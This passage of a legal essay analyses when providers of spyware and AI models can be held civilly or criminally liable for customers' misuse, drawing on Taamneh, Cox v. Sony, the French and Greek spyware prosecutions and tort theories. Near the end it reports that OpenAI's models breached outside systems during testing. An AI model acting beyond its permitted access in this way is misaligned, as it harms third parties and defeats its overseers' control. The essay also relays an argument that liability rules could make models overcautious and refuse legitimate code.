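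The Supreme Court addressed this view in a case about a terrorist attack. On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit members and raise money, and had done too little about it. The family did not need a judge to create a right to sue, because the Antiterrorism Act expressly allows lawsuits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They had to show that the companies' conduct met that description.

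In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the justices took their framework from *Halberstam v. Welch*. That 1983 case was about a woman who kept the books for her partner's burglaries, and whom the court held liable for a murder he committed during one of them. It requires a plaintiff to prove that:

- the person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury;
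- the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity; and
- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

To judge whether help was substantial, courts consider the nature of the wrongful act, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, its relationship with the wrongdoer, and its state of mind. The less the defendant helped, the more evidence of a guilty state of mind the plaintiff needs, and vice versa. These factors are meant to identify defendants who "consciously and culpably" took part in a wrong to help it succeed.

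The family's claim failed because they did not show that the companies had knowingly and substantially assisted the attack. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous court that the companies had treated ISIS much like any other user. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the shooting, and most of their complaint concerned what the companies had failed to do. They identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illegal ends. The family also alleged that Google had reviewed ISIS videos and approved them for a share of advertising revenue, but this did not save the claim because the complaint gave no figures and did not describe the videos.

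The Court did not require a close link between the help and one particular crime. A defendant may assist without knowing every detail of the plan. It may even be liable for everything an organisation does if its help is pervasive and deliberate enough, which was the basis for the burglar's bookkeeper's liability.

Mexico tried to show help of this pervasive kind when it sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico argued, among other things, that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit two years after *Taamneh*. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Kagan wrote for the Court that a manufacturer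 does not become the accomplice of every independent shop that it "fails to make follow the law".

Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sales. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. It also had not alleged that they treated lawbreaking dealers any differently from honest ones. TLB's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit but Denies Blanket Immunity* points out that the decision still does not give gun makers blanket immunity. A complaint that tied a manufacturer to specific dealers and sales would be much stronger.

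### An internet provider that kept serving infringers

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to detect illegal file sharing, and over about two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox's policy was to warn subscribers, then suspend their service, and to consider ending it after 13 notices. In that period it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified, but a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held Cox liable for continuing to serve customers it knew would infringe, but ordered a new decision on the amount.

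All nine justices disagreed with the Fourth Circuit. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement. The file-sharing companies in *Grokster* (2005), for example, had promoted their software as a tool for it.
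- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people could lawfully use it to record programmes and watch them later.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Thomas added that a provider is not liable merely because it knows of infringement and does too little to prevent it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability.

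Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have applied the general law of aiding and abetting, as in *Taamneh*. That law also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If a man hands over a gun, certain that the other person will shoot someone, the law may treat him as having intended the shooting even if he did not want it. Cox's knowledge was not specific enough to support that inference. Cox could learn from a notice which connection had carried the infringing files, but not whether the infringer was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

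*Cox* is a copyright decision, and the majority based its two categories on copyright precedents. Neither Congress nor the Court has applied those categories to hacking, torture or invasion of privacy. State courts can also develop their own rules on aiding and abetting. A model provider accused of helping a police force spy on a journalist could cite *Cox* as a sign that the Court is generally reluctant to hold suppliers liable, but a court would more likely start from *Taamneh*.

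### A model with millions of users

These decisions most help a provider that offers the same general-purpose model to everyone. The provider can be certain that some of its users are writing fraudulent emails or harassing former partners. The gun manufacturers had the same kind of certainty about illegal sales, and it did not make them liable. If the provider forbids these uses in its terms and gives the offenders no special treatment, a plaintiff would have little evidence that it wanted them to succeed.

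The comparison with an internet company is imperfect, though. Thomas described social media platforms as services that mostly transmit what their users upload, and likened them to email and mobile phones. A model produces something new. If a stalker asks how to find a woman who has moved house, and the model searches public records and works out her new address, it has contributed far more than his broadband connection did. Batt mentions a German ruling that Google can be liable for false statements in its AI summaries because Google, not a third party, generates the text. That case did not concern helping a wrongdoer, but similar reasoning would make a model's help look more substantial.

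Under *Taamneh*, the more substantial the defendant's help, the less evidence a plaintiff needs about the defendant's state of mind, but the plaintiff still needs some. If nobody at the company knew about the stalker, it is hard to say that the company consciously took part in what he did.

### A model tuned for one agency

A supplier that did what Cisco allegedly did would probably be liable even under this view. The plaintiffs say the company advertised its products for use against Falun Gong, which looks like inducement. They also say it designed a system to recognise the group's members and worked closely with the officials persecuting them. Cisco won because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, so a case with similar facts and a valid state tort claim could end differently.

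A model provider that tunes a model for a single agency is somewhat closer to Cisco's position, but tuning alone is weak evidence that the provider intended misuse. If a police force asks for a version that summarises case files in the local language, the provider has an ordinary reason to build it, even if officers might later use it on a journalist's articles. But suppose the force asks for a model that uses reporters' call records to identify their confidential sources, and the provider trains and tests one for that purpose. The provider has then given the customer special treatment, and it knows what kind of people the customer wants to find.

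Even then, the provider could reply that police sometimes have lawful grounds to look for a source, such as when someone has leaked a protected witness's name. Under the *Cox* majority's test, one substantial lawful use would show that the service is not tailored to wrongdoing. The plaintiff would then have to prove inducement, perhaps with a sales presentation that promised to expose hostile reporters. Under the less rigid *Taamneh* test, a court could consider the custom training, the length of the relationship and the provider's knowledge together.

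Spyware raises the same difficulty. A journalist whose phone the police infected could argue that Pegasus is a tool for unlawful surveillance, but NSO would answer that police can also use it with a warrant. WhatsApp instead complained about misuse of its own servers, which a foreign judge's warrant would not have excused. Whether a tool has substantial lawful uses can therefore depend on which victim is suing.

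### An account that stays open after warnings

Suppose a research group tells the provider of a hosted model that a police force has used the model to unmask a journalist's sources. The group names the journalist and gives dates. The provider does nothing, and a few months later it renews the police force's contract.

The provider could point out that Cox received more than 163,000 notices and was still not liable. It could add that the Court in *Taamneh* found no general duty to cut off customers who misuse a service. If courts extended the *Cox* majority's rule beyond copyright, these arguments would probably succeed.

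Under the *Taamneh* approach, the provider's position is weaker than Cox's. The provider knows much more than Cox did, because the warning names the wrongdoer and the victim, and the provider may be able to confirm it from its own records. The model's help was also closely connected to the harm, since the police used the model to find the sources. The family in *Taamneh* could not show such a link between ISIS's use of social media and the nightclub attack.

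The provider might answer that it cannot know which of a police force's thousands of officers will do this again. Sotomayor accepted a similar argument for Cox, which sold connections to smaller internet companies, universities and hospitals without knowing who used them. The argument is less convincing for a police force, which is normally responsible for how its officers conduct investigations, whereas a hospital is not responsible for a visitor who downloads music illegally. If the force ordered or tolerated the search for the journalist's sources, the provider's customer is itself the wrongdoer.

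The provider's response to the warning would also matter. Thomas counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in its favour even though Cox had disconnected very few people. A model provider that investigated, demanded an explanation and restricted the account would have a good argument that it did not want the misuse to continue, even if its measures failed. It would not have that argument if it had helped the force hide its activity from researchers.

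### Whether an intent rule rewards not looking

Critics object that a supplier protected by an intent rule has little reason to find out what its customers are doing. The head of the record companies' trade association, quoted in PBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels*, complained that Cox had "knowingly facilitated theft". Sotomayor argued that under the majority's rule, an internet company could safely sell a connection to a man who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy.

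Her example shows a different problem from deliberate ignorance, because the company in it knows everything it needs to know. If knowledge can never make a supplier liable, the supplier can investigate misuse without adding to its liability, but it has no legal reason to act on what it finds.

The more flexible test that Sotomayor prefers gives suppliers an incentive not to look at what their customers do, because specific knowledge can count as evidence of intent. A provider that records and reviews its customers' requests may be collecting evidence against itself. NSO reads its customers' logs only with their permission, and Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks the copies of Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Governments have security reasons for wanting such arrangements, but the arrangements also limit what a plaintiff could prove the supplier knew. American courts have a partial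 remedy called wilful blindness, which lets them treat a person as knowing a fact if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine would help most where the supplier had already received a credible warning.

Suppliers reply that a rule based on knowledge would be worse. Thomas warned in *Taamneh* that such a rule would make any communications company liable for wrongdoing it knew about and failed to stop. A general supplier always knows about some wrongdoing, so it would have to pay for its customers' crimes whether or not it had behaved badly. The sums could be enormous, as the $1 billion verdict against Cox shows. To protect itself, a supplier might cut off anyone who attracted a complaint, including innocent people who share a connection with an infringer.

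This reply is convincing for a company with millions of customers it barely knows, but much less so for a contract with one police force. If the provider ended that contract after confirming the misuse, no household or hospital would lose its service. Nor would the provider be insuring anyone, since it could avoid liability by ceasing to help once it knew. A rule that held providers liable only when they had specific knowledge of an identified customer's misuse would therefore avoid most of the consequences Thomas feared. Sotomayor's concurrence comes close to such a rule, though only one other justice joined it.

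## The view that knowing supply makes the vendor an accomplice

On this view, a vendor is an accomplice to a crime if it sells a tool knowing the buyer will use it to commit that crime, even if it would have preferred a law-abiding buyer. The criminal law of some countries already holds suppliers responsible for what they knew about a particular customer, and the defendants are often individual managers.

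### How much an accomplice must know

French law comes closest to this view. Under article 121-7 of the penal code, anyone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence is an accomplice. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, interpreted "knowingly" in a 2021 case about payments to ISIS by the Syrian subsidiary of the cement company Lafarge. It held that a person is an accomplice to crimes against humanity if they know that the perpetrators are committing such crimes, or are about to, and help them. The accomplice does not have to share the perpetrators' aims, and wanting only to keep a business running is no defence.

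German courts are more cautious about everyday goods and services. They treat someone who supplies them as an accomplice if he knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime. They usually don't if he merely thinks a crime is possible, unless the risk was so obvious that he had in effect chosen to help a likely offender.

American prosecutors normally have to prove more than knowing supply. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that to be guilty of aiding a crime, a person must take an active step to further it and must want it to succeed. A conspirator must join an agreement intending that the crime be carried out. *Cisco v. Doe* did not change these rules, because it concerned who may bring a civil suit.

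Knowledge can still be evidence of a seller's intent, especially if the product is dangerous. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. The company had offered discounts for bulk orders and kept selling after a government warning. The Court contrasted morphine with sugar, which a grocer may sell to a bootlegger without joining his business. Unlike spyware, a general-purpose AI model is more like sugar than morphine.

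### Complicity in torture

The French investigations of Amesys and Nexa Technologies test the view most directly, because the suspected crime is complicity in torture. Amesys sold an internet monitoring system called Eagle to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Nexa, run by former Amesys managers, later sold a similar system to Egypt. Both systems intercept network traffic without breaking into phones. Human rights groups filed complaints alleging that the two governments used the systems to find opponents whom they then tortured.

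In June 2021, investigating judges in Paris charged the former head of Amesys with complicity in torture in Libya. They charged three Nexa managers with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances in Egypt. To bring such charges, French judges need serious or consistent evidence of involvement, which is much less than proof of guilt. The Paris Court of Appeal annulled the charges against Nexa and its managers in December 2022 and made them "assisted witnesses", a status between witness and suspect.

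The prosecution's best evidence of knowledge in such a case is the buyer's reputation. Gaddafi's security services were notorious for torture long before Amesys sold them anything. But the Lafarge ruling involved payments to an organisation whose purpose was wholly criminal, whereas even a brutal interior ministry investigates ordinary crimes. A prosecutor would have to show that the managers knew the ministry would use this system to find people it was going to torture. The prosecutor would also need evidence that the system helped the ministry do so, and that evidence may exist only in the ministry's files.

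### Illegal interception: the Greek verdict

Prosecutors in Greece avoided that difficulty by charging the defendants with the hacking itself. On February 26, 2026, a judge in Athens convicted Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, his associates Sara Hamou and Felix Bitzios, and the businessman Giannis Lavranos. Lavranos was linked to Krikel, a company that had bought Predator, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The offences were interfering with a personal data filing system, violating the secrecy of communications and illegally accessing an information system.

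The case covered 87 phones. The Press Project's *Predator wiretapping trial* reports that the hackers succeeded with five, including the journalist Thanasis Koukakis's. The other 82 counts were for attempts. The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve at most eight years, and suspended the sentences pending appeal. In ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026), John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab called it the first conviction and prison sentence for an executive of a mercenary spyware company.

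The verdict supports the knowing-supply view less than it may seem to. According to The Press Project, the judge said the four had decided on the acts jointly, with other accomplices, and carried them out "with common intent", not that they had sold a tool knowing what the buyer would do. This finding makes them perpetrators, and it requires a more culpable state of mind than knowledge.

The prosecutor's argument connecting the defendants to the hacking is more useful for other cases. News 24/7's *Wiretaps* reports that the prosecutor, Dimitris Pavlidis, said in his closing speech that it did not matter whether the defendants had written the code or "pressed the button to send the message". Greek criminal law does not punish companies, so he looked for the people who had made the companies' decisions. His evidence included a February 2021 request to quadruple the capacity of a data centre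 near Athens, which he took to show that the operation was growing. He also said that Krikel's official head, who was paid €700 a month, signed police contracts without reading them while Lavranos ran the company.

Pavlidis also argued that any use of Predator in Greece was illegal, and that nobody had obtained the approvals lawful surveillance would have needed. If so, a manager who knew about the Greek operation could not have believed it was lawful. A vendor selling to a country where police can get a warrant for spyware would have a better defence.

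The trial did not settle who the customer was, and the four defendants were convicted of acting with others whom no court has identified. The government had blamed private actors, but Dilian said after the verdict that Intellexa sells only to governments and law enforcement agencies (To Vima, *Intellexa founder Dilian challenges government spyware narrative*). He also said that the company keeps no operational access after delivery, that the authorities who use the technology are responsible for its lawful use, and that no evidence had tied him to the acts. Pavlidis noted that about a third of the 87 targets had also been under surveillance by EYP, the Greek intelligence service. But the Supreme Court prosecutor had shelved a case against EYP in 2024, according to Maltezou and Souliotis.

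In the leaked training video that Amnesty International analysed, an instructor logs in to a live customer system. This undermines Dilian's claim about access. But the video dates from 2023, about two years after the attacks on Koukakis, so it is better evidence of what Intellexa's staff could have known about later customers.

The convictions are not final. A three-judge court is due to begin hearing the appeal on December 11, 2026, and To Vima's *Greece wiretapping case appeal set for December 2026* reports fears that some offences could become too old to prosecute. The trial judge had also sent the record to prosecutors to consider espionage charges. In November, the Supreme Court prosecutor shelved a separate complaint seeking an espionage investigation, because it contained no new evidence (Δούνης, *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών από τον εισαγγελέα*, 2026). Eight victims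 have sued Intellexa and people linked to it for €1 million each (The Straits Times, *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, 2026).

### Spain and Germany

Spanish judges have struggled to get evidence. In 2022 one of them, José Luis Calama, opened an inquiry into Pegasus infections on the phones of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the defence minister. He shelved it in July 2023 because Israel had not answered his requests for help, then reopened it in April 2024 after France sent information from its own Pegasus investigation. Without Israel's cooperation, it is hard to establish who attacked the phones, let alone what NSO knew.

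A separate case in Barcelona targets the vendor's managers. Andreu Van den Eynde, a lawyer for Catalan politicians, complained that someone had infected his phone with Pegasus. In early 2025, the provincial court allowed investigators to treat as suspects three people who had held senior posts at NSO or its affiliates. The suspected offences, which involve illegal access to his phone and private information, require intent. Being named a suspect does not establish guilt, and NSO's contract with a customer would not by itself prove that its managers knew about Van den Eynde.

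In May 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich spyware group, with deliberately exporting surveillance software without the required export licence. This offence does not require a hacking victim. The charges concern a 2015 contract, worth about €5 million, to supply Turkey's intelligence service. Prosecutors alleged that the managers had disguised the sale by naming a Bulgarian company as the buyer and the Turkish customs authority as the user.

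If that is true, it is good evidence that the managers knew they needed a licence, but much weaker evidence that they knew whom the Turkish service would spy on. A conviction would therefore mean that they exported spyware without a licence, not that they were accomplices in the surveillance.

### Selling remote-access software to hackers

Spyware vendors can say in their defense that their customers are governments, but American prosecutors have also pursued people who sold the public software with ordinary uses. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, which let a user control another computer remotely. IT departments routinely use similar software, but NanoCore could also steal passwords and secretly switch on a webcam. Huddleston sold it for $25 on Hack Forums, a site popular with aspiring hackers.

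Taylor Huddleston told the Daily Beast that he had built NanoCore for schools and businesses with little money, and that he had disabled the copies of users he caught hacking. But in July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting that he knew some buyers intended to use it maliciously. He was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

Customer support played a larger part in the case of Colton Grubbs, who sold a similar program, LuminosityLink, to more than 6,000 people for $39.99 each. He called it a tool for system administrators, but he emphasised in his marketing that it could be installed without the victim noticing and could evade antivirus software. He also admitted helping customers who wanted to get into other people's computers without permission. He pleaded guilty and received a 30-month prison sentence in 2018. A seller who gives that kind of help is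 knowingly helping with a particular planned crime.

Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether the advertising and support were enough to prove intent. But the cases show that American prosecutors look for this kind of evidence when a tool has lawful uses.

### When a model provider's staff might be accomplices

Just Security examines two other American prosecutions for similar evidence. Staff at Backpage, a website known for prostitution adverts, rewrote illegal adverts and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason, so the outcome is not a ruling that FedEx's conduct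 was lawful.

Suppose a police force has a documented record of arresting journalists and torturing them to learn their sources. A sales manager at a model provider reads about this, then agrees to supply a custom model that identifies reporters' sources from their call records. An engineer tunes the model. A support worker then helps an officer troubleshoot a search about one named reporter.

The sales manager faces the greatest legal risk. She knew the force's record and made the decision, and in Greece Pavlidis pursued the people who made decisions. If the police torture the reporter's source, French prosecutors could argue that she knowingly helped. She could answer that she expected the force to use the model in leak investigations that a judge had approved. This would be harder to believe if the force had never sought a judge's approval before.

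The support worker knows the reporter's name but may know nothing about the torture. The engineer may know neither, especially if the manager described the project as software for sorting phone records. Criminal liability depends on each person's own knowledge, so a prosecutor could not add together what the three knew. In the United States, the prosecutor would also have to show that the accused wanted the crime to succeed.

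The vendor's liability also depends on the charge. The Greek offences fit an AI agent that breaks into the reporter's email, because the break-in is a crime whatever the police do next. They fit the call-record model less well, because analysing records that the police obtained lawfully may not be a crime. In that case, the vendor could not be an accomplice unless the police later committed a crime.

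A provider's managers might also face charges for their own recklessness, even if they did not want the customer to succeed. Just Security compares them with Marjorie Knoller, who ignored warnings and about 30 earlier incidents before her dogs killed a neighbour. A California jury convicted her. A developer who received repeated, credible warnings of serious and imminent harm, and refused to adopt a well-known safeguard, could be in a similar position. But Just Security considers the overall risk to developers low, and notes that a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a car with a dangerous fuel tank.

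### The defence of general availability

A provider that sells the same model to everyone and enforces a ban on criminal use has a better defense against American prosecutors, for the same reason it does in a civil suit. These practices also help in Germany, because a provider that knows only that some customer may offend has not sided with any particular offender. Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said in August 2025 that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. His speech was about digital assets, and it does not bind foreign prosecutors or his successors.

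Banning misuse is a weak defence if the vendor doesn't enforce the ban. Huddleston said he had cut off hackers, but he kept selling to people he knew were hackers. A provider that bans harassment in its terms and then helps a police force track down a reporter would weaken its defence in the same way. At least in France, the general availability of a product also gives little protection to staff who know about a specific crime and keep assisting.

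Another objection is that these prosecutions can punish the wrong people. Dilian's lawyer, quoted by Rozen, said that "governments bear full responsibility" for how they use such tools after purchase. That goes too far, since two people can be guilty of the same crime. But he has a point that it is unfair to sentence the suppliers when nobody from the state stands trial. The best remedy would be to prosecute the officials as well, which would also produce better evidence of what they told the vendor.

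## The view that the maker must guard against foreseeable misuse

Suppose nobody at a model provider knew that a police force would torture a journalist's source, but anyone who looked up the force's record would have seen the danger. On a fourth view, the provider may be liable for supplying a dangerous tool to the wrong customer or leaving out safeguards that would have prevented the harm, even though it did not break into anything, want the torture or knowingly help.

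American law can hold a maker liable for foreseeable misuse in three ways, none of which requires intent. Negligence makes a company liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a company that blasts rock pays for the damage however careful it was. All three are mainly state law, so the details vary by state.

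By September 2025, no lawsuit by spyware victims against a vendor in the United States or Britain had reached a final resolution, according to *404 Accountability not found* (Brackett and Roberts, 2025). The rulings that support this view therefore come from disputes over other dangerous things, such as anthrax and explosives, and can be applied to spyware or AI models only by analogy.

### Negligence and the customer's crime

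A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a kind of harm the law compensates. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models. He also considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them already.

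People whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury ordinarily owe a duty of care to those they endanger. Courts are more reluctant to impose this duty when someone else's crime or carelessness causes the injury. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to check that buyers have driving licences. But in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax must take care that nobody steals it and uses it to kill. As Ramakrishnan reads the cases, courts often recognise a duty when someone steals a dangerous thing and the resulting harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe.

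A general-purpose model is usually closer to the car. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack and empties somebody's crypto wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable just for releasing the model. But he also rejects the view of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who would hold companies liable only for products built to meet particular customers' needs, never for the underlying model. A model tuned for one police force might be such a product, so its provider could be liable even under Ng's rule.

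A supplier can also be careless in its choice of customer. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer that gives a powerful unreleased model to a private party who plainly lacks the competence or disposition to use it safely. The developer is careless in handing over the model, even though nothing is wrong with the model itself. People make a similar complaint about spyware vendors, who choose each customer and sign a contract with it.

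NSO's vetting of customers was no defence to WhatsApp's hacking claim, but it would be central to a negligence claim. A jury could consider what NSO checked before it licensed Pegasus to an agency and how quickly it acted on complaints. NSO's record of suspending or dropping customers would help its case, though the jury could also hold against it the 2015 contract with Ghana, which did not limit use to cases of terrorism or crime. Choosing not to investigate would protect a supplier less than it does under a rule that requires intent, because the jury could consider what a reasonable supplier would have found out.

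American judges sometimes describe the breach of a duty with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent for skipping a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a provider could review a police force's record before each renewal for $20,000. Without a review, there is a 1% chance that the force will use the model to find and injure a source, causing a $5 million loss, so the expected loss is $50,000. If the review would halve that chance, it would prevent $25,000 of expected loss, more than its cost, and skipping it would be negligent. Such figures are seldom available in real cases, and juries usually decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

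Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The plaintiff has to show that the provider's carelessness, not just its model, led to her injury. If the provider failed to check the police force's record, she must show that it would have refused the contract had it checked. The provider could also argue that, if it had refused, the police would have bought a rival's model or downloaded an open-weight one and found the source anyway.

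Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would help a source whom the police tortured if the provider had sold to a notoriously violent force without asking any questions. It would not fully answer the point about rival models, which are much easier to get than rival spyware.

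The need to prove causation also gives developers a bad incentive. The provider of a hosted model can keep logs that show who used it and how, but when a hacker downloads an open-weight model, the victim may never learn which model the hacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can therefore make itself harder to sue by releasing a model's weights, which is riskier, though under a negligence rule it must weigh that advantage against the risk that a jury will find the release itself careless.

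### Whether a tool that works as intended can be defective

A product may be defective because of a mistake in manufacturing, a flaw in its design or a missing warning. Misuse cases mostly concern design flaws. In many states the plaintiff must point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the manufacturer could have made at an acceptable cost. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once a plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

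Pegasus harms a journalist by working as NSO designed it to, so her lawyer would have to describe a safer design. A safer Pegasus might let NSO read its logs without the customer's permission, so that the company could spot abuse early. NSO already configures each system to reject phone numbers from countries outside the licence, so it would be hard to argue that technical limits on customers are impossible. An AI model could be made safer in more ways, such as by refusing requests to identify a reporter's sources or by alerting the provider's staff to such requests.

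Some courts instead judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works badly for victims of misuse, because the consumer is often the person who hurt them. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, people injured by the bomb sued the maker of its fertiliser. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, in part because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. If a court asked what the police expected of Pegasus, the journalist would lose for the same reason. Ramakrishnan criticises the fertiliser ruling, arguing that the injured people's expectations were the ones that mattered.

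Product liability also doesn't cover mistakes outside the product. A negligence claim covers cases where a provider's employees ignore an alert about a police account, or where the only mistake was selling to that force, even if the model itself is well designed.

There is still a dispute over whether software is a product at all. Brackett and Roberts explain that the law has tended to treat it as text, or as something intangible that copyright and licences govern. Recent rulings point both ways:

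- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot is a product. The companies settled before trial.
- A Missouri appeals court said the same of Lyft's ride-hailing app in 2025.
- A federal judge in California held in 2023 that some features of social media platforms are products, but a California state judge decided in the same year that the platforms are not.

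Product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so a custom model that a company sells to a police force looks more like a product than a free download does. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability almost certainly doesn't cover a developer that releases open weights without a commercial motive.

### Blasting, spyware and advanced AI

Novo argues in *Spyware Blasts* (2025) that victims could sue spyware vendors in California under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. She knows of no earlier spyware case in which plaintiffs tried this. California courts weigh six factors when deciding whether the rule applies, and these factors do not support applying it equally to spyware and AI models.

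| Factor | Spyware | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A significant risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Present if surveillance leads to violence; doubtful if the customer only copies data | Low in most uses; higher for models that can hack |
| The harm could be great | Yes | Yes, for some capabilities |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Novo infers this from repeated abuses; vendors cite their vetting | Safeguards are imperfect, though a provider can refuse risky customers |
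| The activity is not in common use | Few companies sell spyware, though more than 80 countries have reportedly bought it | Hard to show, and dangerous capabilities are spreading |
| The activity is unsuitable for its location | Unclear, since attacks happen remotely | Unclear for the same reason |
| The danger outweighs the value | Disputed, because police can use it lawfully | Hard to show for a tool with so many uses |

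Novo compares spyware to blasting with explosives, the classic example of an abnormally dangerous activity. In both cases, the company profits from the activity and knows the danger, and the victim does nothing to cause the harm. A zero-click attack, for example, can infect a journalist's phone without the journalist opening a message. Novo also argues that vendors have no workable way to prevent misuse, because they cancel contracts only after the damage is done.

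The third factor is a problem for her side because critics of the industry usually argue that vendors could choose their customers much more carefully. If that is true, reasonable care would remove a good part of the risk, and negligence is the more natural claim. A New York court reasoned similarly in 2023 when it refused to call a Chinese laboratory's virus research abnormally dangerous, because the researchers could take precautions even though the virus was dangerous.

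Novo identifies a bigger difficulty. Explosives do damage without anyone else's help, but spyware does harm only when a government aims it at someone. American courts have refused to hold gun owners strictly liable when somebody else uses their gun in a crime. Novo replies that Congress has given gun makers an immunity that spyware vendors lack. This does not quite answer the objection, because Oregon's highest court rejected strict liability for a gun maker in 1985, twenty years before that immunity existed. The court reasoned that strict liability requires the danger to come from the activity itself, not from improper use. Novo's second reply is stronger. Unlike a gun maker, a vendor that picks the exploit for each target and supports the attack is doing part of the dangerous activity.

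Novo considers the claim possible but difficult in California, and she advises against trying it in Britain.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had breached outside systems during testing, Porcaro (2026) made a similar argument about AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. AI companies concede that their models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails will always be imperfect. Porcaro argues that if care cannot remove the danger, the companies should pay for the damage without a long trial about what care required. He would let a victim recover from both the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it. He admits that courts have traditionally applied strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to injuries and damaged property, not to stolen data or financial loss.

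Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and an influential summary of American tort law exempts activities in common use from it. He also thinks strict liability would make models too cautious. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused a piece of code would have reason to refuse the code to everyone, including people who need it to defend their own systems.

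Another of his objections concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

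Gabriel Weil, another law professor, replies that negligence cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution prevents, because the developer cannot be faulted for omitting one. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all can be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court said something similar about medicines in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to take.

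Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing when a provider sells a model that somebody else runs. Porcaro's proposal is stronger for a company that runs the dangerous model itself, as OpenAI did in its tests, because the rule about sellers does not protect such a company. A hosted agent that breaks into an email account for a police officer is a mixed case, since the provider sells the model and also runs it.

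### Losses the courts may not compensate

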